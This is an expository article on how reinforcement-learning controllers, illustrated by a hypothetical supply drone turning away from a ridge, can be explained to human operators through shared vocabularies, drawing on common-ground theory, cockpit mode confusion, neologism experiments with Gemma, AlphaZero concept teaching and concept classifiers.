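# Shared vocabularies for explaining reinforcement-learning controllers to human operators

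## Learned controllers, their operators and the idea of common ground

Reinforcement learning trains software to act by trial and error. The software tries actions, usually in a simulator, and receives a numerical score for what follows. An algorithm then adjusts the software so that well-scored behaviour becomes more likely. Engineers have used the method for game-playing programs, robots and aircraft. The result is a controller, a system that takes in measurements and outputs actions. The operator is the person who assigns the controller's missions, supervises them or can override it. Research on explainable reinforcement learning tries to make the behaviour of such controllers understandable to people. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Saulières, 2026) reviewed more than 250 papers and found no consensus even on how to classify them.

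Much of the difficulty in explaining a controller to its operator comes from vocabulary. An operator thinks in terms such as "blocked", "low fuel" and "too risky", but the controller computes with numbers, and its training doesn't ensure that those numbers form groups that match the operator's words. An explanation system therefore needs words that the operator will understand as intended and that are also true of the controller.

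### How a learned controller chooses

A state is a description of the situation at one moment. Saulières writes it as a list of features, $f_1, f_2, \dots, f_n$, each with its own range of values, such as an altitude in metres or a battery charge between 0 and 1. In each state the controller takes an action, the world moves to a new state, and the controller receives a reward, a single number that scores the step. The policy, written $\pi$, is the rule the controller uses to choose actions. A deterministic policy gives one action for each state, $\pi(s) = a$, while a stochastic policy gives a probability for every available action, $\pi(a|s)$. On a real aircraft the sensors rarely capture the whole state, so the controller works from partial observations and often keeps an internal summary of earlier ones.

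A reward scores a single step, and a step with a high reward can lead to a bad state, so training aims to maximize the total reward. The value of a state under a policy is the expected sum of rewards from that state onwards if the controller follows the policy. The action value, $Q^{\pi}(s,a)$, is the expected sum if the controller takes action $a$ in state $s$ and follows the policy afterwards. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) treats the search for the policy with the highest expected sum as an instance of maximum expected utility, the standard rule of rational choice in decision theory.

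One way to estimate an action value is to simulate. A rollout, as *Rollout Sampling Approximate Policy Iteration* (2008) defines it, is a simulated run that begins in state $s$, takes action $a$ for the first step and follows the policy from then on, up to some horizon of $T$ steps. With $K$ such runs, the estimate is their average total reward:

$$\hat{Q}(s,a) = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K}\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\gamma^{t}\, r_t^{(i)}$$

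Here $r_t^{(i)}$ is the reward at step $t$ of run $i$, and $\gamma$ is a number no greater than 1 that makes later rewards count for less.

### A drone and a ridge

In a hypothetical example, a supply drone is flying into a headwind, 120 m above its launch site, with 35% of its battery left. A ridge ahead rises 180 m above the launch site. The operator expects the drone to fly straight on and climb over the ridge, but it turns left.

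| State as the controller receives it | State as the operator would describe it |
|---|---|
| altitude: 120 | "below the top of the ridge" |
| highest terrain on present heading: 180, at distance 1,500 | "there's a ridge in the way" |
| highest terrain 40° to the left: 60 | "open valley on the left" |
| battery: 0.35 | "getting low" |
| wind along track: −9 | "strong headwind" |
| distance to drop point: 6,000 | "nearly there" |

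The operator's descriptions are vaguer than the numbers, but they add context. "Low" compares the charge with what the rest of the trip needs, and "in the way" assumes a planned route, which is not among the features.

Suppose that the reward is +100 for a delivery, −200 for a lost aircraft and −1 for each minute in flight. Every run ends in a delivery or a loss, $\gamma = 1$, and the controller picks a new heading every ten seconds. Of 100 rollouts that begin with the left turn, 95 end in a delivery, and the average flight lasts 12 minutes, so the estimate is 95 − 10 − 12 = 73. Rollouts that begin with "straight on" score 70 on average, because only their first ten seconds are straight and the policy then turns left anyway. The operator, however, meant the whole route over the crest. To score that route, the simulator has to keep the drone on it. The wind is stronger at the top, and 80 runs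 in 100 end in a delivery, with an average flight of 10 minutes, which gives 80 − 40 − 10 = 30. So the answer to "why not straight on?" is a difference of 3 points if the question is about the next ten seconds, and 43 points if it is about the whole route.

Neither figure is much of an explanation. The 43 points combine missed deliveries, lost aircraft and minutes in the air, and do not show whether the wind, the battery or the terrain caused the difference.

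### Why the network holds no reason

When states are continuous or very numerous, a table cannot list an action for each one, so designers use a neural network as the policy instead. Each layer of the network multiplies its inputs by stored weights, adds up the products and passes the sums through a simple non-linear function. The last layer yields the action or the probabilities. Training adjusts the weights in small steps in whatever direction raises the expected reward. The reward gives the left turn a score but no explanation of why it was good, and training does not require any intermediate result to represent "ridge" or "low battery". Some intermediate results may do so anyway, which experiments can test. But the network contains no written reason for the turn that someone could look up, and it may not even have turned left because of the terrain. If every high ridge in the simulator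 came with a strong headwind, a network that responded only to the wind would have earned the same reward in training, and the difference would appear only when it met a high ridge in calm air.

Older designs gave an operator more to inspect. In drone racing, modular pipelines follow a planned trajectory, which an engineer can draw on a map. *MonoRace* (2026) reports that neural networks trained with reinforcement learning (deep reinforcement learning) are now the state of the art and increasingly replace these pipelines. The racing policy in *Superhuman Safe and Agile Racing through Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) outputs only collective thrust (the combined push of the rotors) and body rates (the speeds at which the aircraft should rotate about its axes), with no command for "left". A low-level controller on board carries out these commands.

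Showing operators the network's arithmetic would not help much either. Early AI programs worked by logical inference and could supply a trace of their steps, but Gunning and Aha, in *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program* (2019), judge that these explanations fell short of what users needed because summarizing a system's inner workings is not enough to explain it. Designers can either train a policy in a readable form, such as a set of rules or a decision tree, or keep the network and produce explanations for it afterwards. Gunning and Aha see a tension between performance and explainability, with the best-performing methods often the hardest to explain, though they illustrate this with a notional graph rather than measurements.

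An explanation of the left turn can fail in several unrelated ways, however it was produced. "It turned to avoid rain" uses familiar words but is false in this case. A printout of the network's weights is accurate, but the operator can't understand it. "It turned because of the ridge" may be familiar and true but still leave the operator unable to predict what the drone will do at the next ridge with 60% of its battery left.

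### Common ground

Psychologists who study conversation have a detailed account of how two people come to understand each other's words. *Grounding in Communication* (Clark and Brennan, 1991) describes common ground as mutual knowledge, mutual beliefs and mutual assumptions. For knowledge to be mutual, both people must have it and each must take the other to have it. Grounding is the process by which they add to their common ground.

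In their leading example, Alan asks Barbara whether she and her husband have a car. She replies "have a car?", he says "yeah", and she then answers no. Clark and Brennan argue that Alan had not asked his question until Barbara understood him, whereas on the standard view of speech he had asked it as soon as he uttered it. They argue that a contribution to conversation is complete only after a presentation phase, in which one person offers an utterance, and an acceptance phase, in which the other gives evidence of having understood it.

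Perfect understanding is out of reach, so people aim only to meet the grounding criterion, which is that both parties believe the listener has understood "to a criterion sufficient for current purposes". Clark and Schaefer (1989), in *Contributing to Discourse*, had earlier written "well enough for current purposes". People need more evidence of understanding when more depends on it. Brennan, in *The Grounding Problem in Conversations With and Through Computers*, imagines Don arranging to meet Michael at a restaurant. If Don will be at the bar anyway and Michael's punctuality matters little, Don needs less evidence that Michael has understood. Similarly, in the ridge example, an operator who only wants to rule out a malfunction may need only the word "terrain", but one who must choose a route for five more drones before dark needs to know what counts as blocked, and at what battery level.

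Clark and Brennan think that people look for positive evidence that they have been understood, and that assuming understanding until somebody objects would lead them to accept too much. The three kinds of evidence they describe as most common are acknowledgements such as "uh huh", continued attention, and a relevant next turn, such as a fitting answer to a question. An expert guiding a novice through the assembly of a pump, for example, describes the spout and waits for an "okay" before saying where it goes. When understanding fails, the parties repair it, and speakers often invite the repair. A speaker who is unsure of a name says it with a questioning tone and waits for a correction.

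Alan could be replaced by a screen that reads "Left turn: route blocked". Clark and Brennan set aside one-way media such as books and television, so applying their account to the screen extends it, but it fits rather well. They distinguish four conditions a listener may be in: unaware that anyone spoke, aware of it without having caught the words, having heard correctly, and having understood what the speaker meant. A one-way display receives no feedback to show which condition the operator is in. If an operator reads every word correctly but wrongly takes "blocked" to mean closed airspace, the screen does not change.

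Repair is also missing, since the operator cannot ask "blocked by what?" and get an answer. Any misunderstanding then persists while later messages depend on it. One advantage of a display over speech is that the operator can reread the text. An "OK" button would add some acknowledgement, but a person can press it without having read anything. The operator's next move would be better evidence of understanding. If the operator routes the next drone through the valley, they have probably understood "blocked", but this counts as grounding only if some part of the system compares the move with what the message meant.

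A display also lacks shared history with its operator. *Improving Common Ground in Human-Machine Teaming* (Wray, Kirk and Folsom-Kovarik, 2022) addresses shared history for machines, applying a later version of Clark's framework to military teams in which a person and a software agent work together. In its example, the two are monitoring an airspace. The agent would send a friendly aircraft, hawk1, to identify track 313 by sight because the track may be hostile, but the operator wants hawk1 on a combat air patrol instead.

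The framework sorts the possible sources of this disagreement by when the common ground should have formed. Some common ground comes from training and doctrine before the mission. For example, operators may have learned new tactics that involve ignoring aircraft not heading for friendly forces, while the agent still follows an older rule to identify whatever it can intercept. Some comes from earlier events in the mission, as when the operator has told the agent that track 313 is not hostile. The rest concerns the current situation, where the operator may not have noticed the track. Each of these sources could produce the same conflict on the screen, but each needs a different repair.

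For human teammates, earlier missions are part of the common ground. The agents that Wray and colleagues describe do not remember them, so an operator cannot usefully refer to how the team solved a similar problem yesterday. The agents may also lack terms that the operator uses. For example, a person may write a rule for "fast-moving threats", a loose category that the agent has no definition for.

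Wray and colleagues single out two needs as acute: firmer initial common ground, and a closer match between what the person and the machine perceive. This ranking is an expert judgement based on their experience of building such systems, consultation with other specialists and documents such as procurement requirements. They ran no experiment to test it. They also hypothesise that an agent could address these needs by modelling its own understanding, the operator's probable understanding and the overlap between the two.

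The idea of common ground is also hard to apply to a learned controller. Common ground consists of mutual beliefs, and the ridge drone's policy has no input for what the operator believes. Wray and colleagues have in mind agents with explicit procedures, which someone could at least compare with the operator's own, whereas a network has only weights. Strictly speaking, then, the operator and the controller share no common ground. In a looser but still useful sense, one can ask whether the operator and the software that produced the word on the screen apply it to the same situations, and whether anyone has checked.

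### What DARPA asks of an explanation

DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense, launched a programme on explainable AI in May 2017. One of its projects, COGLE, aimed to establish common ground between a simulated drone and its users about the terms used in explanations. Gunning and Aha report that DARPA defines an explainable system as one that can explain its rationale to a human user, characterise its strengths and weaknesses, and convey how it will behave in future. One of their example users is an operator who sends an autonomous vehicle along a route and must understand its decision-making to use it properly on later missions.

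The definition contains three requirements, and a system can meet any of them without the others. In the ridge example, "The drone turned left because the climb into the wind risked draining the battery" gives a rationale. Even if it is accurate, the operator still has to guess whether the drone would have gone straight on with 45% charge, and how often its left turns end well.

An operator can answer that last question from a record of results. "In simulation it delivers in 95 of 100 flights like this one, and in far fewer when the valley is foggy" describes a strength and a weakness, and the operator could use it to keep the drone at home on a foggy day without knowing why it turns where it does. A line on the map showing the next two minutes of flight conveys future behaviour but gives no reason for the turn. It also looks the same whether the drone is about to deliver its load or run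 out of power on the far side of the valley.

The demands also require different evidence. Checking a rationale means inspecting the controller or varying its inputs, for instance by removing the headwind in the simulator to see whether the drone still turns. Assessing strengths and weaknesses requires many flights under varied conditions. Whether an operator understands how the controller will behave is a fact about the operator, so Gunning and Aha hold that only experiments with people can measure how effective an explanation is. DARPA's measures therefore include the user's mental model, the picture of the system that the user relies on to predict its behaviour. In the programme's scenario for autonomous systems, the operator reads the explanations in a review after the mission and then decides which future tasks to delegate. The reason for one left turn helps with that decision only as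 far as it also applies to flights the drone has not yet made.

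## When operator and controller divide the world differently

The reason given for one left turn applies to later flights only if its words identify the situations in which the drone turns, and the operator may have no word for those situations. A concept, here, is a distinction that a person or a controller makes between situations, whether or not it has a name. People make one when they call some routes "blocked" and others clear, and a controller makes one when it acts differently on either side of a boundary in its inputs. Vocabulary mismatch is a difference between an operator's concepts and the distinctions that govern the controller's actions.

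Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, describe the concepts and knowledge of people and machines as two overlapping sets, each with parts outside the other. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025), in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, use the same picture but expect that concepts which seem shared would turn out to differ on careful inspection. A shared word can hide a difference in which situations it covers, or in how finely each side divides them.

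### Four kinds of mismatch

Sometimes the operator has a concept that the controller lacks. The ridge drone, for instance, has no input for the operator's planned route. If the operator redraws the route while the readings stay the same, the policy's choice doesn't change. An explanation system could print "left the route to save battery", which the operator would understand, but it would wrongly suggest that the drone will rejoin the route on the far side of the ridge. In the COGLE project, the missing concept was "blocking".

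The controller also sometimes makes a distinction for which people have no word. Suppose that simulator tests show the drone turning away from a ridge whenever the climb would use more than a fifth of its remaining charge and lower ground lies within 40° of its heading. Pilots have no name for that class of situations, but a sentence can describe it. A network's boundary may instead depend on all six inputs at once, in a way too complicated for a sentence of usable length. The standard example is the 37th move that the program AlphaGo played in the second game of its 2016 Go match against Lee Sedol. The move surprised the commentators and Lee himself, and Hewitt and colleagues write that people have yet to understand the general concept behind it.

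One word can also cover different situations for the operator and the controller. Let $H_w$ be the flights on which the operator would use the word $w$, and $M_w$ the flights on which the display shows it. Suppose the display shows "blocked" whenever the straight route scores at least 20 points below the best alternative, as it did at the ridge, where the gap was 43. The operator uses "blocked" only for terrain that no drone could cross. Over 100 flights, the display shows the word 30 times. The operator would have used it on 12 of those flights and on none of the other 70. An operator who checks the display against routes they already consider blocked will see "blocked" every time. But on the other 18 flights, which are in $M_w$ but not in $H_w$, the operator may read "blocked" and ground a fully charged drone that would have crossed the ridge easily.

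Finally, the operator and the controller may represent the same concept at different levels of detail. The operator and the display might apply "strong headwind" to the same flights, while the drone climbs against a wind of 7 m/s and turns away at 9 m/s. The phrase then describes both flights, so it doesn't help the operator tell them apart. The operator may also make the finer distinction, for example between a bare ridge and one that carries a power line, when the controller receives only a single number for the highest terrain.

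A more specific word helps in the wind case, and a new definition or label helps with "blocked", but rewording can't fix the drone case. An honest answer there tells the operator that the controller doesn't represent a route. If the route matters, an engineer has to add it to the inputs and retrain the controller.

### Mode confusion in the cockpit

Pilots had trouble with shared labels long before anyone put a neural network in an aircraft. An autopilot mode determines the kind of target the autopilot is set to reach or hold, such as an altitude, a rate of descent or an angle of descent, and the cockpit displays the name of the active mode. In *Pilot Interaction with Cockpit Automation II* (1994), Nadine Sarter and David Woods gave 20 airline pilots experienced with this kind of automation a simulated flight that tested their knowledge of it. The pilots knew the mode names, but most of their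 difficulties came from gaps in their understanding of how the modes worked and from losing track of what the automation was doing, especially in unusual situations when time was short. In *How in the World Did We Ever Get into That Mode?* (1995), Sarter and Woods argue that flexible automation increases the need for mode awareness, the ability to follow what the automation is doing and anticipate what it will do next.

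Confusion about an autopilot's mode may have contributed to a crash in January 1992, when an Airbus A320 of the French airline Air Inter flew into a mountain near Strasbourg, killing 87 people. Investigators thought it plausible that the crew had meant to set a descent angle of 3.3° while the autopilot was in vertical-speed mode. In that mode, "33" commanded a descent of 3,300 feet per minute, roughly four times as steep.

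The term "mode confusion" covers two different faults. A pilot may be wrong about which mode is active, or may know which mode is active but associate its name with the wrong set of behaviours. Only the second is vocabulary mismatch proper. A clearer display may correct the first fault but will not correct the second. For an autopilot, a manual could in principle correct the second, because engineers wrote the modes and can list the conditions under which each one engages. Nobody wrote the ridge drone's "blocked" into its network, so its conditions have to be found by experiment.

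### The case for the operator's own words

If the two sides divide the world differently, one of them has to do the translating. Kambhampati, Sreedharan and colleagues (2021), in *Symbols as a Lingua Franca for Bridging Human-AI Chasm*, put that burden on the machine. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. People and AI systems should communicate in whatever way serves the people.
2. They could do so through the system's internal representations, through raw data such as images, videos and trajectories, or through symbols.
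3. Making people learn the internal representations would be a poor way for us to design our own future, and an exchange of raw data alone would put an intolerable mental load on them.
4. A learning system has little reason to develop abstractions that line up with human ones.
5. The system should therefore keep an interface made of symbols that already mean something to its user, whatever it uses for its own reasoning.

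The argument depends heavily on the claim about mental load, for which Kambhampati and colleagues offer no measurement. They suggest that this load may have led humans to evolve symbolic language, and they point out that people coin terms even for largely tacit skills such as basketball. They would still allow pictures and demonstrations, but they argue that tasks people can discuss explicitly also need a symbolic channel.

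On this view, the network can produce the left turn exactly as before. A separate component then explains the turn by building a small model of the decision from the operator's terms, for instance "crossing a ridge into a strong wind requires a battery that isn't low". The explanation uses familiar words, but it may be wrong, as Kambhampati and colleagues acknowledge. They call any learned link between word and state "noisy at best", and they expect most word lists to be incomplete, so the system must be able to detect when a term is missing.

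Hewitt and colleagues object that a familiar label encourages people to see what they hope to see. In 2017 OpenAI found a single unit in a language network that tracked the sentiment of a text reasonably well, and it became known as the "sentiment neuron". Hewitt and colleagues would call its concept sentiment$_M$, as a reminder that it probably differs from human sentiment in systematic ways that have yet to be found. Kambhampati and colleagues, however, want each word to follow its user's understanding. For specialised vocabularies, they propose collecting positive and negative examples from the person who supplied the concept. Anyone can then use those examples to measure how often the display and the operator disagree about a word such as "blocked".

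This reply answers only half of the objection. The label has to match both the operator's use of the word and the boundary at which the controller changes its behaviour, and examples from the operator ensure only the first match. A display could apply "blocked" exactly as the operator would on every flight, even if the drone was turning because of the wind.

Human words may often come close to what a learned system represents. In *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022) studied a chess program that learned entirely by playing against itself, with no reward for human-like play. They could still accurately recover many human chess concepts from its network. But finding a concept in a network does not show that the network uses it to choose a move.

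### The case for new words

Hewitt and colleagues start from the premise that people and machines conceptualise the world differently, which makes understanding and controlling machines a communication problem. People coin words when they need a concise way to refer to a concept, so Hewitt and colleagues conclude that people should coin words for machine concepts and for the human concepts that machines fail to grasp. They also assume that successful words are neither so exact that they hardly ever apply, like a word for the precise placement of the chairs around one table, nor so general that they convey almost nothing, like "thing". New words would also combine with old ones, as "house" does in "houseboat" and "courthouse".

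They disagree with the view that the gap will close by itself as models grow, which others support by noting that larger models already write passable poetry and code. They argue that adversarial inputs, where a change that means nothing to a person drastically alters a machine's response, will probably persist, and that superhuman systems should widen the gap by doing things people do not yet know how to do. To those who would prefer a complete map of the network's circuits, they reply that neuroscientists have mapped every neural connection of the worm *C. elegans* without reaching a meaningful understanding of it.

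The most important rival view here is that existing words are enough, because a longer description can always replace a missing term. Hewitt and colleagues largely accept this. They agree that ordinary language may be able to describe any concept, but object that the description could be long and cumbersome. Their title says that we can't understand AI with our existing vocabulary, but this concession supports only the weaker claim that doing so is inefficient. The difference matters considerably to an operator, because a sentence about ridges, charge and lower ground is inconvenient to read on a small screen in flight but easy to read in a review afterwards.

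Their demonstration used Gemma 2B, a small language model from Google. A language model stores an embedding, a list of numbers, for each word it can read. The experimenters added one new word $w$ with its own embedding $E_w$, froze everything else in the model, and adjusted only those numbers:

$$\min_{E_w}\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,\,y_c,\,y_r)}\big[\mathcal{L}(x, y_c, y_r)\big]$$

Here $x$ is a prompt that contains the new word, $y_c$ is a response with the desired property, and $y_r$ is a response without it. The loss $\mathcal{L}$ falls as the model becomes more likely to produce $y_c$ relative to $y_r$. If the prompt doesn't contain the new word, the model behaves exactly as it did before.

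Two of the words communicated human concepts to the model. One was for answer length. When prompts asked for a stated length, such as 600 to 1,000 words, the ordinary model never met the limits on the test instructions, but it met them much more often with the new word. The other word was for variety. When asked repeatedly for a whole number from 1 to 9, the ordinary model kept choosing 5 or 7, so 100 guesses gave it only about a 20% chance of hitting a target number, compared with 69% after ten uniformly random guesses. The new word made the model's guesses far more varied.

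Only one word went from machine to human, which is the direction an operator needs. The experimenters had Gemma score its own answers and trained a word, good$_M$, on the contrast between the highest-scoring and lowest-scoring ones. When asked for "extremely good$_M$" answers, Gemma produced answers that it scored at 3.8 out of 5 on average, against 3.2 when asked for "extremely not good$_M$" answers, though the training had included no negations. The word therefore had some effect on the model and could be combined with ordinary English. But nobody tested whether a person who received the word could predict which answers Gemma would favour. Hewitt and colleagues used existing words to describe sample output, calling the good answer "effusive" and the bad one a refusal. They also say that new words do not solve the problem of whether an explanation reflects the machine's actual concepts.

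A follow-up came closer to testing whether existing words suffice. Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025), in *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, trained new words for seven simple properties, such as flattery and brevity, in a larger Gemma model. They then asked the model what each new word meant, replaced the word in the prompt with the model's answer, and checked whether this produced the same behaviour. They scored each wording by the share of the gap it closed between the model's default behaviour and the training examples.

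| Wording in the prompt | Average over seven properties | Frequent use of the word "like" | Deliberately wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| New word | 92% | 103% | 103% |
| Long description in ordinary words | 83% | 32% | 127% |
| Best single synonym | 39% | 5% | 24% |

On average, a long description in ordinary English did nearly as well as a new word, while single existing words did badly. This is roughly consistent with the concession about long descriptions. However, results varied widely between properties, and the test measured only how the wording affected the model.

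In the same experiments, the model offered "lack" as a synonym for its new word meaning "single-sentence answer". When the experimenters asked for "a lack answer", the model's responses shrank from an average of 42.9 sentences to 15.8. Responses from Gemini-2.5-Flash, a different Google model that had never encountered the new word, shrank from a median of 37 sentences to 4. Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues call "lack" a machine-only synonym. An explanation that used it would be in plain English and would accurately describe the model's behaviour, but it would mislead nearly every reader.

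### Teaching AlphaZero's concepts to grandmasters

If machines make useful distinctions that people lack, it should be possible to find some and teach them. Schut and colleagues tried this with AlphaZero, the program that McGrath and colleagues had studied. It chooses a move by combining a neural network with a search through possible continuations, and so it leaves a record of the line of play it preferred and the lines it rejected. Schut and colleagues assumed that a concept corresponds to a direction $v$ among the network's internal activations, and looked for directions that separate the preferred line from the rejected ones:

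$$\min \lVert v \rVert_1 \quad \text{such that} \quad v \cdot z^{+}_{t} \;\ge\; v \cdot z^{-}_{t,j} \quad \text{for all } t \le T,\ j \le \tilde{T}$$

The vector $z^{+}_{t}$ holds the activations at step $t$ of the preferred line, and $z^{-}_{t,j}$ holds those of a worse line that branches off at step $j$. Minimising $\lVert v \rVert_1$, the sum of the absolute values of the entries of $v$, keeps most of the entries at zero. For concepts that help a player avoid something, the inequality is reversed.

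The procedure yields many candidates, which two filters then narrowed. The first tested whether a concept could be taught to an earlier version of AlphaZero that chose the same move as the finished program in fewer than 20% of the concept's example positions. This student had to learn more from those examples than from random positions out of AlphaZero's games, and 97.6% of the candidates failed. The second filter tested for novelty. A concept passed if activations from AlphaZero's own games reconstructed it better than activations from grandmasters' games did, and 27.1% of the remaining concepts failed. Passing means that a concept is poorly represented in human games as AlphaZero's network encodes them, but a human player may still have thought of it.

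Four grandmasters took part: Vladimir Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave. Each worked on three or four concepts, with about four puzzles per concept in each round. They first solved puzzles unaided, then studied the same puzzles with AlphaZero's calculations, then solved new puzzles on the same concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

| Grandmaster | Before | After |
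|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Together, the four went from 13 correct answers out of 52 (25%) to 24 out of 51 (47%). Scores rose on 8 of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on 3 and fell on 2.

One of the successful concepts involved a bishop, which the grandmaster developed to a natural square, e3. AlphaZero first moved it to g5 to provoke a pawn move that weakened the black king, then withdrew it to e3. The weakness later made a queen sacrifice work. Players have long known how to provoke weaknesses, but combining this with a sacrifice for long-term gain was new. This grandmaster solved none of the concept's four puzzles before the lesson and two of four new ones after it.

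The study is unusually relevant to operators because the right answer to each puzzle is whatever AlphaZero would play. The grandmasters' scores therefore measure how well they can predict the machine, and the lesson improved them. But the evidence is thin. Schut and colleagues call the study a proof of concept and acknowledge that the lesson may simply have primed the players to look for odd moves, though they think players this strong are less susceptible to that. A control group that studied unrelated AlphaZero positions could have settled the question, but only the machine student had such a comparison. The reported precision also looks too high. Schut and colleagues give an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept with a standard error of 0.12, but if the 13 concepts are the sample, the counts of rises and falls imply a standard error of at least 0.3.

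Players who learned a concept did not always use it, either. *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023), an earlier account of the experiment, reports that in the final round the players often mentioned AlphaZero's move in their comments and then chose another. One player rejected a pawn advance because the opponent could reply with a rook move that held on to extra material, whereas AlphaZero evaluated the rook as badly placed there.

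The result partly supports the case for new words. It supports the premise that a machine can make useful distinctions that people don't usually make, and that at least some people can learn them. But the grandmasters were taught with unlabeled examples, and Schut and colleagues say they bypassed the need for a new language by relying on the players' talent for spotting patterns. When they describe a concept, they use phrases such as "dynamic piece maneuvers that span the chess board" and warn that these oversimplify. They think a truly novel concept may require a new term, though their experiment did not compare teaching with a term to teaching without one.

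An operator could learn in the same way from pairs of flights, one in which the drone crossed a ridge and one in which it turned away from a similar ridge. But these players are in the top 0.004% of those ranked internationally, and they still missed more than half of the puzzles after the lesson. Schut and colleagues note that less expert people may need something other than examples.

The two camps disagree less than their papers' titles suggest. Kambhampati and colleagues accept that human vocabulary may be too poor to explain superhuman systems helpfully, and that such a system would then have to teach people new concepts, much as tutoring software does. The camps still disagree about whether the people or the system should adapt first. For an operator with a mission to run, explanations should start with familiar words, use a sentence where no single word fits, and introduce a new term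 only when that sentence keeps recurring and knowing the term helps the operator predict what the aircraft will do. A new vocabulary is more useful to someone who studies the controller for months.

### Words whose meaning depends on the mission

Both camps tend to write as if a word's meaning is fixed once learned. Lynn, Latiff and colleagues (2024), in *Human-AI Common Ground for Training and Operations*, argue that people build concepts on the spot, influenced by their goals and surroundings. For example, how close a drone must be to count as "near" its target depends on whether it carries a long-range or a short-range sensor. People also blend concepts to make sense of unfamiliar things. Told that "the greeble is on the table", a reader who has never heard of greebles infers that they are probably physical objects, small and light enough for a table to hold. Several concepts may also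 fit one scene equally well, so teammates have to negotiate which to use.

If this is right, a fixed word list can fail even when every entry was correct when written. At the ridge, 35% charge is "getting low" with six kilometres left to fly into a headwind, but plenty for a flight home with a tailwind. Word lists also go out of date. *Neologism Learning as a Parameter-Efficient Alternative to Fine-Tuning for Model Steering* (2025) cites work by Zheng and colleagues (2024) in which replacing a single word with a newly coined near-synonym nearly halved machine translation performance, on average.

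Designers can make context part of a word's definition. A test for "low" can include the remaining distance and the wind, and a test for "near" can include the sensor's range. This works for the influences that a designer has foreseen. Professions can also keep a word's meaning from drifting by agreeing on a definition. In air traffic control, "minimum fuel" is a radio call with a set meaning, however loosely pilots talk about fuel in casual conversation. Such agreements take training and practice, and they suit a few critical terms better than a whole vocabulary.

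Lynn and colleagues go further and call it a fallacy that objects have intrinsic definitions. In their view, a definition holds only as far as the parties share goals and perceptions. They propose a system that stores concepts as structures with parts and attributes, scores how well each one fits a scene, and lets context influence the choice. Somebody still has to supply the initial concepts, and because the system's categories describe the scene, they would still need to be tested against the distinctions that a learned policy acts on. Their point about negotiation is harder to address with a better definition. If the operator calls a valley "open" and the display marks it "blocked" because of fog, both labels may rest on reasonable concepts, but a one-way display gives the operator no way to settle which one the next flight should depend on.

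## Tying the operator's words to the controller's states

When an operator calls a valley "open" and the display marks it "blocked", nobody can settle the disagreement without knowing exactly when the display shows each word. A concept classifier defines when a word applies, using a test that takes a state and returns yes or no for one named concept, $c(s) \in \{0, 1\}$. A set of classifiers turns the ridge drone's six numbers into statements such as "ridge ahead" and "strong headwind", and an explanation system can then look for the statements that account for what the drone does.

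### From a word to a test

In *Bridging the Gap*, Sreedharan, Soni and colleagues (2020) obtained the vocabulary in two ways. For Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game in which an explorer climbs ladders and dodges skulls, they wrote ten concepts per screen themselves. For Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes a box to a target, they had 13 students play modified versions and describe whatever seemed relevant to particular actions. The students produced 25 distinct concepts for one version and 38 for the other. The researchers discarded four descriptions they could not understand, though a follow-up question might have clarified them.

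Asking each operator for a full vocabulary would be tiring, so Sreedharan and colleagues suggest building a shared database of terms for each field. In *State2Explanation*, Das, Chernova and Kim (2023) instead used expert sources, taking their terms for the board game Connect 4 from published strategies and their terms for Lunar Lander, a simulated spacecraft landing, from the game's reward function. Language models can also propose terms.

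The simplest classifier is a handwritten rule. "Ridge ahead" could mean that the highest terrain on the present heading is above the aircraft, as when the aircraft is at 120 m and the ridge is at 180 m. Other concepts, such as "rough ground" in a camera image, are easier to recognise than to define. For these, people label states as positive or negative examples, and a training algorithm fits a function that separates the two. Sreedharan and colleagues used about 600 positive examples for each Montezuma concept and twice as many negative ones, training on 70% of them and testing on the rest. Their Montezuma classifiers took the 256 bytes of the game's memory as input, and their Sokoban classifiers took pictures of the board. Average accuracy exceeded 99% in both games.

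However, the researchers turned each student's description into a program that labelled the examples, so those figures measure how often a classifier agrees with the program, not with the student who supplied the word.

High test accuracy can also hide poor performance in use. A third of the Montezuma test examples were positive, but during play the concepts held in between 0.05% and about 20% of states. Suppose a classifier has the average error rate, 0.28%, on both positive and negative states. The rarest concept holds in 50 of every 100,000 states. The classifier detects nearly all of these but also raises about 280 false alarms, so roughly 85% of its "yes" outputs are wrong. Some of the words operators most need to rely on, such as "engine failure", describe rare conditions.

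A classifier can also take as input the activations of the controller's network, which are the intermediate numbers $h(s)$ that the network computes from the state. Such a classifier is often linear and returns "yes" when $w \cdot h(s) + b > 0$. If it succeeds, the activations carry information about whether the operator's word applies, which a classifier on raw states can't show.

### When do you turn left?

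A program can use concept classifiers to summarise a policy. Hayes and Shah (2017), in *Improving Robot Controller Transparency Through Autonomous Policy Explanation*, built a system that lets a robot answer questions from the people working alongside it. They applied it to hand-written control logic and to controllers trained by reinforcement learning, with and without neural networks. To answer "when do you do X?", the system takes the states in which the robot does X and looks for the shortest logical formula that describes them. The formula is built from named predicates, each of which is a concept classifier with a phrase attached.

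For the ridge drone, the system would record many simulated states, note the action in each, and label each state with the predicates that hold. Suppose the drone turns left in every state labelled "ridge ahead", "lower ground on the left" and "strong headwind", and does something else whenever any of the three is missing. The formula for turning left is then the conjunction of all three, and the system answers, "I turn left when there is a ridge ahead, lower ground on the left and a strong headwind."

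The system's answer depends on which states it has recorded. If strong headwinds and high ridges always occur together in the simulator, the system can drop either phrase and still describe every recorded turn. It will choose the shorter formula, although the shorter and longer formulas can make different predictions for a high ridge in calm air. An operator may also easily mistake the conditions in the formula for the reasons the drone turns.

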